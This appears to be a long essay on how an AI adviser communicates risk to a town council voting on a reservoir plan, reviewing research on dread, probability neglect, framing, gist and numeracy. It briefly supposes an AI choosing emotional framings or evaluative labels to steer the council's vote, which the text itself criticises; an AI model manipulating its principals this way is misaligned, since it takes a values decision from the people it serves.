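An adviser can combine the planners' discipline with the surgeons' range of outcomes, and add the probabilities that both groups tend to leave vague. The adviser should start with a plausible bad case, one that experts would expect if things went wrong, and describe what would happen, how much warning people would have, who would be harmed and what would remain afterwards. The adviser should then explain how much worse things could get and why. Each case needs its own probability, given over the same period, with and without the plan.

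The chance given for a worst case must match its description. Every extra detail makes a scenario less probable, so a breach at 3 a.m. on a stormy Sunday in January is far less likely than a breach that kills about 1,200 people. The adviser should give the chance of the whole group of similar events and present the detailed scenario as one example.

Suppose the engineers think the two forms of breach differ mainly in how much warning people get. Over 20 years, the figures come out as whole numbers if the denominator is 100,000:

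| Chance within 20 years, out of 100,000 | Without the plan | With the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Breach with warning, about 100 deaths | 18 | 54 |
| Breach without warning, about 1,200 deaths | 2 | 6 |
| Any breach | 20 | 60 |

The AI could then write: "The dam will almost certainly hold for the next 20 years, whether or not you approve this plan. If it failed, most people would probably have time to leave, but about 100 would die and the lower part of the town would be destroyed. The chance of this is 54 in 100,000 with the plan and 18 in 100,000 without it. But if the dam failed at night and the alarm did not sound, about 1,200 of the 2,000 people in the valley would die. The chance of that is 6 in 100,000 with the plan and 2 in 100,000 without it."

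The adviser should also state which cases it left out and why, because a council can't ask for a case it doesn't know about. For example, it could say, "I have not described breaches caused by sabotage, because the engineers did not assess them."

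## Dread and the neglect of probability

A councillor who has just read how 1,200 people could die in one night may pay little attention to the "6 in 100,000" printed beside the description. Psychologists call the feeling that something is good or bad *affect*, and the habit of judging a thing by that feeling the *affect heuristic*. The habit saves time, but it links judgements that should be separate. In an experiment published in 2000, people who learned that a technology was riskier also judged it less beneficial, and people who learned that it was more beneficial judged it less risky. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* describes two later studies that again found a strong negative link between the two judgements. A councillor frightened by the breach may therefore start to doubt the £400,000 saving, though nobody has questioned it. An AI that began by praising the savings could make the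 dam seem safer.

From the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic, who also worked on the seat-belt study, and his colleagues studied why some hazards frighten people more than others. They had people rate many hazards on qualities such as how new each was and how much people could control it. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, and two dimensions captured most of the differences. *Dread* is high for hazards that people cannot control, that can kill many at once, and that fall on people who did not choose them. *Unfamiliarity* is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to do harm or poorly understood by scientists. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions and bicycles low on both.

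A dam breach ranks high on dread because it would kill many people at once and nobody living downstream could prevent it. It ranks lower on unfamiliarity because people have lived below dams for centuries, though having an AI decide the water level may make the risk seem newer. Neither dread nor unfamiliarity measures how likely the harm is.

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues proposed in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that people's feelings about a risk can differ from their own assessment of it and still drive their decisions. In an early experiment, the heart rates of people waiting for an electric shock were no different when the shock was certain than when its chance was 50%.

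### Paying to avoid a shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested whether probability matters less when an outcome stirs emotion. Participants imagined an experiment that carried some chance of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. They then said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, reports the median answers:

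| Median payment to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People were willing to pay 18 times as much to avoid the penalty when its probability was 99% rather than 1%, but less than 1.5 times as much to avoid the shock. If they had valued the shock in proportion to its probability, a payment of $10 at 99% would imply about 10 cents at 1%, but the typical answer was $7, or 70 times as much.

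Sunstein argues that strong emotion stops people from thinking about probability, so someone who can picture the worst case hardly considers whether it will happen. He tested this by asking about 100 law students the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Half also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful".

| Median payment to remove the risk | Plain description | Gruesome description |
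|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 (mean $194) | $100 (mean $241) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $25 (mean $71) | $100 (mean $133) |

With the gruesome description, a tenfold difference in risk did not change the median payment. The description had a weaker effect on the means. The higher risk still nearly doubled the average payment with the gruesome description, compared with almost tripling it with the plain one. Each group had only about 25 students, who had to pick from seven amounts such as $25, $50 and $100, so a few people could have moved a median a long way.

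Rottenstreich and Hsee also found that people preferred an unemotional prize to an emotional one when either was certain, but preferred the emotional prize when the chance of winning was low. This finding failed to replicate in the large Many Labs 2 project, which found a very small effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's catalogue entry *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. Many Labs 2 did not repeat the question about shocks. However, *A shocking experiment* gave people real shocks and estimated that they weighted probabilities much as people do when they stand to lose money, which is very different from what complete neglect of probability would produce.

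### The affect gap

A fairer comparison would match the emotional and unemotional outcomes in value for each person. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, first asked 40 students what they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a drug. A student who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia might then choose between a drug with a 15% chance of fever and one with a 10% chance of insomnia. The same student would also choose between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. The two choices are equivalent by the student's own valuations.

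The students nevertheless reversed their preference 46% of the time. When the options differed in expected value, they picked the better one in 61% of the money problems and 49% of the drug problems. In a later study that tracked which information people looked at, participants gave less attention to the probabilities when choosing between drugs.

Some of this neglect could arise because the arithmetic is hard. *Valuing Money and Things* points out that people can multiply a probability by an amount of money more easily than by a non-monetary outcome, whatever they feel about that outcome. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, tested this explanation by printing the price each person had put on a side effect next to it, as in "fever (15 francs)". The gap between choices about side effects and choices about money did not shrink. Emotion also seemed to matter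 within the money problems, where people responded less to probability when the losses were large enough to upset them.

Suter and colleagues then asked which rule best predicted each person's choices. Among people who saw no prices beside the side effects, 31% chose drugs as if they were avoiding the worse side effect regardless of its probability. Nobody in that group treated money this way. Another 29% considered probability when choosing drugs, and neither rule fitted the remaining 40%. The choices were hypothetical, and a price typed into a computer may not capture how much someone dreads memory loss. *Money does not stink* used real unpleasant odours, and also found that people chose differently when they risked smelling them than when they risked matched losses of money.

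People may also treat probability differently for different diseases. Colomé, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Tubau (2018), in *Too Worried to Judge*, asked 143 psychology students whether they would recommend a mammogram to a friend or relative, and whether they would recommend a low-salt diet against high blood pressure. Their advice about the diet depended on how likely and how severe they thought the illness was, while their advice about the mammogram depended on severity and worry. However, the average recommendation for the mammogram was 7.3 out of 8, and with nearly everyone at the top of the scale, there was little variation for probability to explain.

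These experiments suggest that emotion usually makes people less sensitive to probability and makes a minority ignore it altogether. An AI should expect a council to include both kinds of reader.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The students in these experiments read the probabilities, but people who learn about a risk by living with it tend to make the opposite mistake. Researchers study this with two buttons on a computer screen that pay out or take away money. One group isn't told the odds, but can press the buttons as often as it likes, without winning or losing anything, before making one real choice. Another group reads the odds instead.

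In one early experiment, people chose between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, which have almost equal expected losses (3 and 3.2). Some people read the odds, while others learned about the options by pressing a button for each. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who pressed the buttons. The second group typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in all, and someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss of 32.

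*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 such choices by more than 6,000 people. On average, the two groups' choices differed by 9.7 percentage points, in the direction that would be expected if people who had learned by experience gave rare outcomes less weight. On this measure, the gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and close to zero when both were risky. It grew as the rare outcome became rarer, but only in choices that included a safe option. Both options in the reservoir vote are risky, since the dam could breach either way, but a councillor may think of refusing as safe.

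The main cause was that people stopped looking too soon. In 36% of trials, they had missed at least one of the possible outcomes. Researchers disagree about whether anything else contributes. Wulff and colleagues found that a description-experience gap remained after they had nearly eliminated this problem, whereas Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found that it reversed. The disagreement matters little for a rare catastrophe, because almost nobody will have seen one.

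*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives the example of a vaccine that causes a seizure in 2 children out of 10,000. A doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing one seizure. By the same arithmetic, if an AI agent's actions each carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, its principal would have to approve 6,931 of them to have an even chance of seeing that harm. At 20 approvals a day, that would take almost a year, and the principal would learn from the safe results what people learn from safe trips without a seat belt, that the risk can be ignored.

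A clean record is some evidence of safety, but much less than it seems. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm per action would get through 500 independent actions without causing harm 95% of the time. An agent ten times as dangerous would do so 61% of the time. A dam with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaching each year has a 95% chance of surviving 50 years, so 50 years without a breach do little to confirm that the true figure is 1 in 100,000. The record is even less informative when the next action is unlike the earlier ones. A council whose AI has scheduled 500 road repairs without a mistake has learned almost nothing about the AI's judgement of dams.

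Experience can also outweigh a written warning. Hertwig and Wulff report that a warning has more effect when it comes at the start of a series of decisions than when it follows safe experiences. They also cite a study of 1,300 settlements hit by major floods, where people began moving back towards the river in the second generation. These findings come from gambles, medicine and natural hazards, so it is uncertain how strongly they apply to people supervising AI. They still give an AI good reason to state a proposal's tail risks when it first asks for approval, and to point out when a proposal differs in kind from everything the principal has approved.

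One bad experience can make people more cautious. Young drivers drove more carefully for at least two months after a severe collision, then partly returned to their old habits. After a single serious mistake by its AI, a council might refuse every proposal for a while, even unrelated ones.

Most councillors will have both the AI's written description of the dam and their own memory of a dam that has never failed. Someone who has lived below it for 40 years may ignore a sentence that alarms a newcomer.

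### A hundred deaths or twelve hundred

Emotion can make people insensitive to the size of a disaster as well as to its probability. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) distinguishes valuing something by calculation from valuing it by feeling. Each addition to the quantity keeps raising the value when people calculate, but quantity matters much less when they go by feeling.

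A councillor who judges by feeling may be horrified by the breach that kills 100 people and only slightly more horrified by the one that kills 1,200. That councillor would overreact to the small chance of a breach and give too little weight to the worst case. Writing "1,200 of the 2,000 people in the valley" instead of "1,200 people" may help, because the reader can see that most of the community would die.

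### Error or value

Sunstein thinks people who neglect probability, reacting equally to a 1% and a 99% chance of the same harm, are not thinking clearly. He argues that government should try to inform them before it gives in to their fear. Neglecting probability can lead to deaths. After the September 2001 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is more dangerous. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* adds that companies and governments also overreact to dreaded risks, partly because they have to answer to the public.

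Slovic has long defended lay people against the charge that they are just bad at statistics. On this view, an expert who counts expected deaths leaves out things that people reasonably care about, including whether those at risk consented, whether they share in the benefits, and whether a whole community could die at once. Dread may be how people register these differences. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) is a cultural critique of Sunstein's later book *Laws of Fear*, which proposes shifting authority over risk away from a frightened public. If fears partly express values, giving the decision to experts also lets them make a choice of values that belongs to the public.

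Sunstein and Slovic disagree less than they seem to. Sunstein accepts that ordinary people are sometimes rational to care about values that experts disregard. He objects only when people focus on how bad an outcome is and ignore its likelihood. Slovic's argument is about how bad an outcome is, and it doesn't justify ignoring the likelihood. A councillor can believe that 1,200 deaths in one night are much worse than 1,200 separate deaths and still care whether the chance of such a night is 6 in 100,000 or 6 in 10 million.

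### The same vote under different values

Over 20 years, the reservoir plan adds 0.084 expected deaths and saves £8 million. It therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit test unless the council values preventing one death at more than about £95 million. UK government departments use a value of a few million pounds. At an illustrative £3 million per death, the 0.084 expected deaths count as a loss of £252,000, far less than the £8 million saved.

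The result can change if the council gives extra weight to deaths that happen together:

| How the council counts deaths | Added loss over 20 years | Result against the £8 million saving |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths count equally | £252,000 | Approve |
| Deaths in the 1,200-death breach count 55 times as much | about £8 million | Evenly balanced |
| Each death counts in proportion to how many die together | about £184 million | Refuse |

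The last row follows from the European limits on accidents that kill many people, which become a hundred times stricter each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. Under that rule, each death in an accident that kills 1,200 people counts 1,200 times as much as a death in an accident that kills one. A council that accepted this weight would be doing what several safety regulators do. A council that used a lower weight could still refuse the proposal if it thought it wrong to impose a danger on residents who had not agreed to it.

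Refusing the plan for this reason commits a councillor to other choices, which refusing out of alarm does not. If the plan added a hundredth of the danger, the loss in the last row would fall to under £2 million, and a councillor who held that value should vote yes, while one who neglects probability would still vote no. Under the same rule, the existing risk of a breach is worth about £92 million over 20 years, so a councillor who refuses the plan for this reason should also be willing to spend heavily on strengthening the dam. Someone who is horrified by the added risk but has no interest in the existing one may believe that causing a danger is worse than leaving one in place. Otherwise, the horror probably comes from having just read about the added risk.

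Sunstein also points out that fear is itself unpleasant and leads people to take burdensome precautions, which a simple count of deaths leaves out. If the plan would make residents sleep badly or move away, the council should count that as a harm even if it thinks they exaggerate the danger. But it should first find out whether a clearer explanation would reassure them.

### Remedies and their evidence

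It is sensible to give people both a number and a scenario, because either one alone can mislead them, but they may not use both. Every student in Sunstein's experiment saw the probability of cancer, but gruesome wording still weakened its effect on their answers. In the study by Colomé and colleagues, icon arrays made the figures easier to understand and changed how likely people thought the illnesses were, but did not change what they recommended.

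How the adviser describes the scenario may matter more than whether a probability accompanies it. The gruesome description added little to what the students could have guessed about a deadly cancer. An account of the breach should therefore include the facts that bear on the vote, such as the warning time and the number of deaths, and leave out details that would only upset people. The adviser should describe the saving just as concretely, for example by naming the services that £400,000 a year would pay for. Sunstein expects people to attend more to probability when they can easily see what they would lose by neglecting it.

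Nguyen argues that patients should hear what can be done about a risk as well as what it would mean for them, because a frightening figure with no remedy may leave them feeling helpless. Much of the support for this advice is argument rather than evidence, but the advice would be easy to apply to the dam. If lowering the reservoir before big storms would remove most of the added danger, the council should read about that option on the same page as the risk of a breach.

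Some of Sunstein's advice suits a government campaign better than an adviser. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he suggests drawing attention to the worst case when people neglect a risk. He thinks officials may calm an excessive fear better by changing the subject or appealing to a shared value than by stressing how small the probability is. He mentions that President Bush encouraged Americans to fly after the 2001 attacks by presenting flying as patriotic. An AI that used these methods would be deciding how the council ought to vote and then choosing the emotion most likely to produce that vote.

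Simulated experience lets people sample outcomes on a computer instead of reading the odds. It might work for the riverside road, where a councillor could click through 20 winters with the plan and 20 without it and would usually see some floods. For the dam, almost everyone would stop before seeing a breach. The designers could force the results to match the true odds, as some of the experimenters did, but they would need 10,000 simulated runs to show 6 breaches with the plan and 2 without. No councillor will click through that many, and if a program ran them all and reported the totals, the councillor would be back to reading the odds.

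The case for pausing before the vote rests mostly on inference. A delay could let the first shock fade, and it would be easy enough for a council, though impractical for an agent that needs an answer in the middle of a task. But fear can also fade too far. The drivers became less careful again as they made more safe trips, and people in the settlements forgot their floods, so a councillor who waits a month may go from dread to indifference without considering the odds. If the council does wait, the AI should show it the full figures again on the day of the vote.

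## Giving the essential meaning along with the figures

A councillor who reads the reservoir figures on Monday may have forgotten "6 in 10,000" by the time of the vote, but will probably remember something like "the dam could fail". According to *fuzzy-trace theory*, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, people take in information in two forms at once. The *verbatim* form is the exact words and figures, and the *gist* is their essential meaning to the person. The theory holds that most adults can use both, but rely mainly on the gist when they decide. If so, an adviser has to get the figures right and also consider what gist the council will draw from them.

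### From "some or none" to exact figures

Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, describes how people arrive at a gist. Without being aware of it, they look for the simplest meaningful difference between their options and move to a finer one only if that fails:

| Level | How a councillor might compare two options |
|---|---|
| Categorical | Some risk or no risk |
| Ordinal | More risk or less risk |
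| Exact | 6 in 10,000 or 2 in 10,000 |

At the categorical level, people treat an outcome as either possible or impossible, without considering its probability. They then apply a value they already hold, such as "saving lives is good", to any difference they have found.

The level can matter a great deal. "No risk is better than some risk" and "less risk is better than more risk" both express a dislike of risk, but *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* reports that people who avoid risks tend to endorse only the first statement, while people who take risks tend to endorse only the second. In one study that Reyna cites, 30% of the adolescents who endorsed only the first statement had started having sex early, compared with 61% of those who endorsed only the second. This correlation doesn't show that the way they thought about risk caused the difference.

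People change levels in a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. They first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million, although the gamble is worth $390,000 more on average. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people choose the $5 million gamble. The switch is inconsistent because the second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options.

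According to Reyna, the first choice is between some money and possibly no money, which makes the certain million attractive. In the second choice, either option could leave a person with nothing, so people compare less money with more instead.

### The Asian disease problem

The best-known test of the theory uses a problem devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. The first programme will save 200 people. The second has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first programme. Another group reads about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people will die. Under the second, there is a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that 600 will. Most of this group choose the second programme.

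Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with *prospect theory*, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each additional life saved or lost matters less than the one before. So saving 200 for certain feels better than a 1/3 chance of saving 600, and losing 400 for certain feels worse than a 2/3 chance of losing 600.

Fuzzy-trace theory explains the same switch without using curves. In the first version, the choice is between saving some people and possibly saving none, so the certain option looks better. In the second, the choice is between some people dying and possibly nobody dying, so the gamble looks better. The exact figures still have some influence. If the gamble offers a 1/3 chance of saving 630 people instead of 600, fewer people firmly prefer the certain option.

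Prospect theory and fuzzy-trace theory predict different results when researchers delete part of the gamble's description. In prospect theory, a 2/3 chance of saving nobody adds nothing to the gamble's value, because anything multiplied by zero is zero, so removing those words should make no difference. In fuzzy-trace theory, those words supply the "none" that drives the choice, so removing them should abolish the effect, and keeping only them should strengthen it.

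In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) tested these versions on 1,697 American adults. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

| Description | Chose the gamble, outcomes worded as gains | Chose the gamble, outcomes worded as losses | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual version | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 |
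| Gamble without its zero outcome | 36.7% | 29.6% | −7.1 |
| Gamble with only its zero outcome | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 |
| Both options described in full | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 |

How people value the stated numbers cannot by itself explain the results in the second and third rows. Prospect theory could account for them if it were extended to cover what readers infer from an incomplete description.

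The last row is a problem for fuzzy-trace theory. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400. According to the theory, when the researcher mentions them and describes the gamble in full, the categorical comparisons should cancel out and the wording should stop mattering. Most earlier studies had found that the wording made no difference in this case, but they were small, and DeKay found a clear difference of about 10 points between the wordings.

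Other theories explain the deletions at least as well. In the *explicated valence account*, people respond to whether a description mentions only good outcomes, only bad ones or both. "200 people will be saved" mentions only a good outcome, so people prefer it to a gamble whose description mentions both. In the *lower-bounding hypothesis*, people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". The only model that also explained the last row was a version of the explicated valence account in which "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved". DeKay had not registered that version in advance and fitted one of its values to the data, but it also fit data from an earlier experiment well.

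All of the theories imply that describing only half of an outcome can change the decision. Whichever theory is right, the adviser should therefore tell the council, for both options, how likely the dam is to hold and how likely it is to fail.

### Trials of gist-based materials

British researchers used the theory to write a three-page leaflet about bowel cancer screening, with phrases such as "most people (98 out of 100)". Health service rules required them to send it with the standard 16-page booklet. *The effect of a supplementary (‘gist-based’) information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge* (Smith, Raine and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial with 964 respondents. Of those sent both, 95.2% had adequate knowledge, compared with 90.9% of those sent only the booklet. The leaflet did not significantly change how many people intended to be screened, and those who got a simple question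 about risk wrong gained no more from it than others.

"Adequate" meant getting at least five of nine true-or-false questions right, and more people passed than said they had read all the material. The test was probably too easy to show much about the leaflet.

Smith, Wardle and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing the socioeconomic gradient in uptake of the NHS bowel cancer screening*, then tested the leaflet on 163,525 people due for screening. Of those who received it, 57.6% completed the test, compared with 57.3% of those who did not. In the poorest fifth of areas the figures were 43.0% and 42.0%, and the researchers found no evidence that the leaflet narrowed the gap between rich and poor. This is strong evidence that adding such a leaflet does little for uptake, but weaker evidence about understanding, because a leaflet that helped some people accept and others refuse could leave the total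 unchanged.

Reyna reports better results from a randomised experiment that taught teenagers the actual risks of their behaviour and also trained them to see those risks in all-or-nothing terms. The teenagers later reported taking fewer risks. But the programme was designed to change behaviour in a particular direction, which an adviser to a council should not try to do.

The experiment closest to AI advice used an automated tool that tracks how web links spread on social media. In *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024) asked 205 online workers whether a link was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. Everyone read an explanation of how the tool calculated its figures. Some also read a section called "The Bottom Line", which explained what high figures might mean.

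On a seven-point scale, people rated the link with clear signs of a campaign above the link with none by 1.0 points without the extra section and by 2.0 points with it. However, both groups rated a third link, which had mixed signs, within 0.15 points of the clear one. The section helped people distinguish a link with no signs from one with some, but it didn't help them distinguish mixed signs from clear ones, and the reservoir decision needs that finer kind of distinction. The section also told people how to use the figures, which the other group wasn't told, so the benefit may have come from this extra information and not from the gist.

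### How to tell whether someone has the gist

Researchers have no standard way to measure a gist. In *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, people rated the risks of a flu vaccine as "none", "low", "medium" or "high". The paper acknowledges that other theorists would call these options vague. In *Informed choice about breast cancer prevention*, women said whether a drug made each of several conditions more likely, less likely or neither. A councillor could pass such a test by answering that the plan makes a breach "more likely", while wrongly believing that the chance had risen to one in two.

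Two measures can also give different results for the same person. Tubau, Colomé and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2023), in *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension*, gave 343 students figures about who catches colds. The students judged whether a habit made a cold more or less likely, first by marking a line and then by giving a percentage. Among those who read the figures as text, 51% of the marks were on the correct side, but only 38% of the percentages were.

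Beliefs affected the answers too. When the correct answer was a 75% chance of a cold, 63% of the marks were on the correct side when the stated cause was sleeping with the window open, and 41% when it was eating oranges. A councillor who is sure that modern dams don't fail may similarly take a reassuring gist from figures that don't support it.

DeKay had to test three versions of the theory because its published form doesn't specify how people compare "some people will not be saved" with "no people will be saved". If theorists can choose the gist after seeing the results, they can explain almost any result. Reyna replies that independent research on mental representations determines the gist in advance, and the predictions about deleted outcomes support this.

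### "Some risk either way"

Many councillors will start by assuming that refusing the reservoir plan is safe. They will see a choice between some risk and none, and reject the plan however small its risk. An adviser can correct this assumption by giving the baseline risk without the plan, but the simplest gist is then "some risk either way", which makes the options look alike despite the threefold rise in risk.

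Allais's second choice gives some reason for optimism. When both options could end badly, people went on to compare less with more, and a councillor who did this would ask which option carried more risk. But the reservoir plan also saves money, so "some money or none" still separates the options, and a councillor could stop there and vote for what looks like a free £8 million. No experiment seems to have tested which comparison people make when a plan combines a certain saving with an increase in an existing risk.

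The adviser should therefore state the ordinal gist, that a breach is more likely with the plan. This would also be true of a 1% increase, so the adviser should add that a breach is three times as likely. The council also needs to know that the dam will almost certainly hold. Reyna does not recommend relying on categories alone either, and considers it a serious error for patients to refuse a drug with a very small risk when they will almost certainly suffer irreversible harm without it.

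### Who chooses the gist

Whoever writes the gist can influence the decision. Emergency patients who probably have a viral infection often want antibiotics, which don't work on viruses. They reason roughly "why not take a risk?", since they are already ill and the drug might help. Many doctors agree, which leads them to prescribe it. Reyna suggests persuading doctors to see the drug as having no chance of helping and a real chance of causing side effects, which would lead them to refuse. Health authorities have good reasons to prefer the second gist, but an AI has no comparable authority to decide how a council should see its dam.

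*Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information in Australian Consumer* reports that the designers of an Australian medicine leaflet made such a choice openly. Their "intended gist" was that most people would not get side effects, so they gave the chance of *not* having one to correct a common overestimate of the risk. An AI could use the same method to stop a council from thinking about a breach.

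*Evaluative labels* such as "high risk" or "poor quality" describe how good or bad a number is. Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues (2022) tested one such label in *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*. The 8,998 participants, from the United States and Britain, read about an imaginary vaccine with a very small risk of serious blood clots. Adding "very low risk" beside the number raised the share willing to have the vaccine by 3.0 percentage points. Adding a comparison with motor vehicle deaths raised it by 2.4 points, and adding both raised it by 6.1 points. Participants also thought the vaccine was safer, but the trial did not test whether they understood the risk better.

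Labels can help. Bonner and colleagues describe research in which words such as "poor" and "excellent" led people who were less skilled with numbers to rely more on figures about the quality of care and less on their mood. But calling a test result "abnormal" changed people's intentions more than the number alone did, and labels have sometimes led people to choose against their own values.

The dam's risk with the plan could be labelled low or high with equal justification. It is "very low" by most everyday standards, but about 300 times the European limit for accidents that kill 100 people. An adviser who gives the council only one of these labels has largely made the decision for it.

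Even the order of the facts can affect people's judgments. *Presenting risks and benefits to patients*, by Bergus and Levin, found that people judging low-risk treatments were less likely to consent if they learned about the risks after the benefits. Order made no difference for two riskier operations on the blood supply to the brain. *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases* (2010) found that order also changed how women saw tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer, but not if they had also read about other threats to their health. An adviser has to put something first, but it can mention the main benefit and the main harm in the same sentence and use the same order for every plan.

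People will form a gist even when none is given, so leaving it out doesn't solve the problem. Nguyen reports that patients often see a fracture risk of 20% or more as low or intermediate, though doctors consider it high. Likewise, councillors told only "6 in 10,000" would each have to decide whether that is reassuring or alarming.

So the adviser should supply a gist, but limit it to what follows from the figures. The adviser can say "three times as likely" or "more than half the people in the valley", but not "acceptable", "safe" or "high risk", because those depend on how the council values lives and money. Before the meeting, the adviser can ask a supporter and an opponent of the plan whether they both accept the wording as fair. The exact figures should follow the gist, so that councillors can check it or form a different one.

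### A complete statement for the council

The left-hand column, read from top to bottom, is the whole statement. As in the earlier example, the engineers are unsure of the dam's present risk but sure that the plan would triple it.

| What the council reads | Why the line is there |
|---|---|
| The dam would almost certainly hold for the next 20 years, with or without the plan. | The likeliest outcome comes first, so that "three times as likely" doesn't suggest a large danger. |
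| The plan would save £8 million in that time, but it would make a breach three times as likely, and the worst breach would kill more than half the people in the valley. | This is the gist. It replaces "some risk either way" with the size of the change, and puts the benefit and the harm in one sentence. |
| For every 100,000 towns in this position, the engineers would expect, within 20 years: | One period, one denominator and one reference class cover all the figures below. |
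| 54 breaches with warning if the towns approve the plan and 18 if they refuse, each killing about 100 people; | The plausible bad case has its own chance under each option. |
| 6 breaches without warning if they approve and 2 if they refuse, each killing about 1,200; | The extreme case has its own chance too. |
| no breach in 99,940 towns if they approve and 99,980 if they refuse; | This completes the description of both options. DeKay's results show how much an omitted outcome can matter. |
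| at least one flood on the riverside road in about 71,000 towns if they approve and 56,000 if they refuse. | The road's risk keeps the same denominator as the dam's. |
| The breach figures could be about three times too high or too low, but the plan would still triple the risk. | One sentence covers the uncertainty, without a separate range for each option. |
| Nobody has assessed sabotage. | This names a case that the estimates leave out. |
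| Is the saving worth the added danger? | A question takes the place of a label such as "acceptable", because the answer depends on the council's values. |

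## Adapting the format to how well a person handles numbers

The complete statement for the council contains more than a dozen figures, which some councillors will find much easier to use than others will. *Numeracy*, the ability to understand and use numbers, varies widely among adults. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested people aged 16 to 65 for its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills. On average, 25% scored in the lowest two of six numeracy levels (Level 1 or below) and 14% in the highest two, according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. The share in the lowest two levels ranged from 10% in Japan to 56% in Chile.

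The OECD's *Adult numeracy skills* explains that adults at Level 1 can do basic sums with whole numbers and find a single figure in a table, but may struggle with a task that takes several steps. To find that the plan adds 40 breaches per 100,000 towns, someone reading the statement has to add two kinds of breach for each option and then subtract one total from the other. If a council of 12 were a random sample of adults, there would be a 97% chance that at least one member scored at Level 1 or below. Real councillors may be more numerate than average, but an adviser can't assume that all of them are.

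### Measuring numeracy

In objective tests, people solve problems. Dieckmann (2008), in *Numeracy*, describes a popular test with three questions, such as how many times a fair coin would come up heads in 1,000 tosses. A longer version has 11 questions, including which of 1%, 10% and 5% is the biggest risk. These questions are too easy to show differences in skill among well-educated people. In *Measuring Risk Literacy* (Cokely, Galesic and colleagues, 2012), 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former students, took the longer version and scored an average of 9.7 out of 11.

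They therefore built the harder Berlin Numeracy Test, which has four questions. One is about a town of 1,000 people, 500 of whom sing in a choir. Of the choir members, 100 are men, and of the other 500 people, 300 are men. What is the chance that a randomly chosen man is in the choir? The town has 400 men and 100 of them sing, so the answer is 25%. Someone who answers 20% has worked out the chance that a choir member is a man. This is the same mistake as confusing the chance of an alarm on a dangerous day with the chance of danger after an alarm.

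A computer version of the Berlin Numeracy Test asks two or three of the test's questions, chosen according to the person's earlier answers, and takes less than three minutes. Cokely and colleagues report that the test predicted people's understanding of everyday risks, such as weather forecasts and claims about products, about twice as well as other numeracy tests. But it suits educated people best. The lowest-scoring quarter of the Berlin group got every question wrong on the written version, so the test would do little to distinguish among people who are weaker with numbers.

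Subjective scales ask people how good they are with numbers and whether they prefer numbers or words. They are quicker and less stressful than objective tests, and Bonner and colleagues report that they predict understanding almost as well. They also measure confidence, which matters because skill with numbers improves decisions mainly among people who trust that skill. A councillor who can do the sums but avoids them may therefore need encouragement more than simpler figures.

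*Graph literacy* is the ability to get information from charts. In one study that Dieckmann describes, 155 people saw a graph of survival on two drugs over 50 years and answered questions about it, such as which year had the largest gap between the drugs. People who rated themselves as more numerate read the graph much better, so a chart is not necessarily easier for someone who finds numbers hard.

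### Mistakes at both ends of the scale

Peters's *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk* describes experiments published in 2006 that compared people with low and high scores on the 11-question test. In one, 100 people rated students' exam results. Some read that a student got 74% of her answers right, and others that she got 26% wrong. Ratings were higher with the first wording, and the gap was larger among the less numerate. Peters suggests that more numerate people convert one figure into the other themselves.

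In another experiment, people could win a prize by drawing a coloured jellybean from either a bowl with 9 coloured beans out of 100 or a bowl with 1 out of 10. The second bowl gave the better chance, but 33% of the less numerate chose the first, compared with 5% of the more numerate. Some showed denominator neglect, explaining that the first bowl gave "more chances to win".

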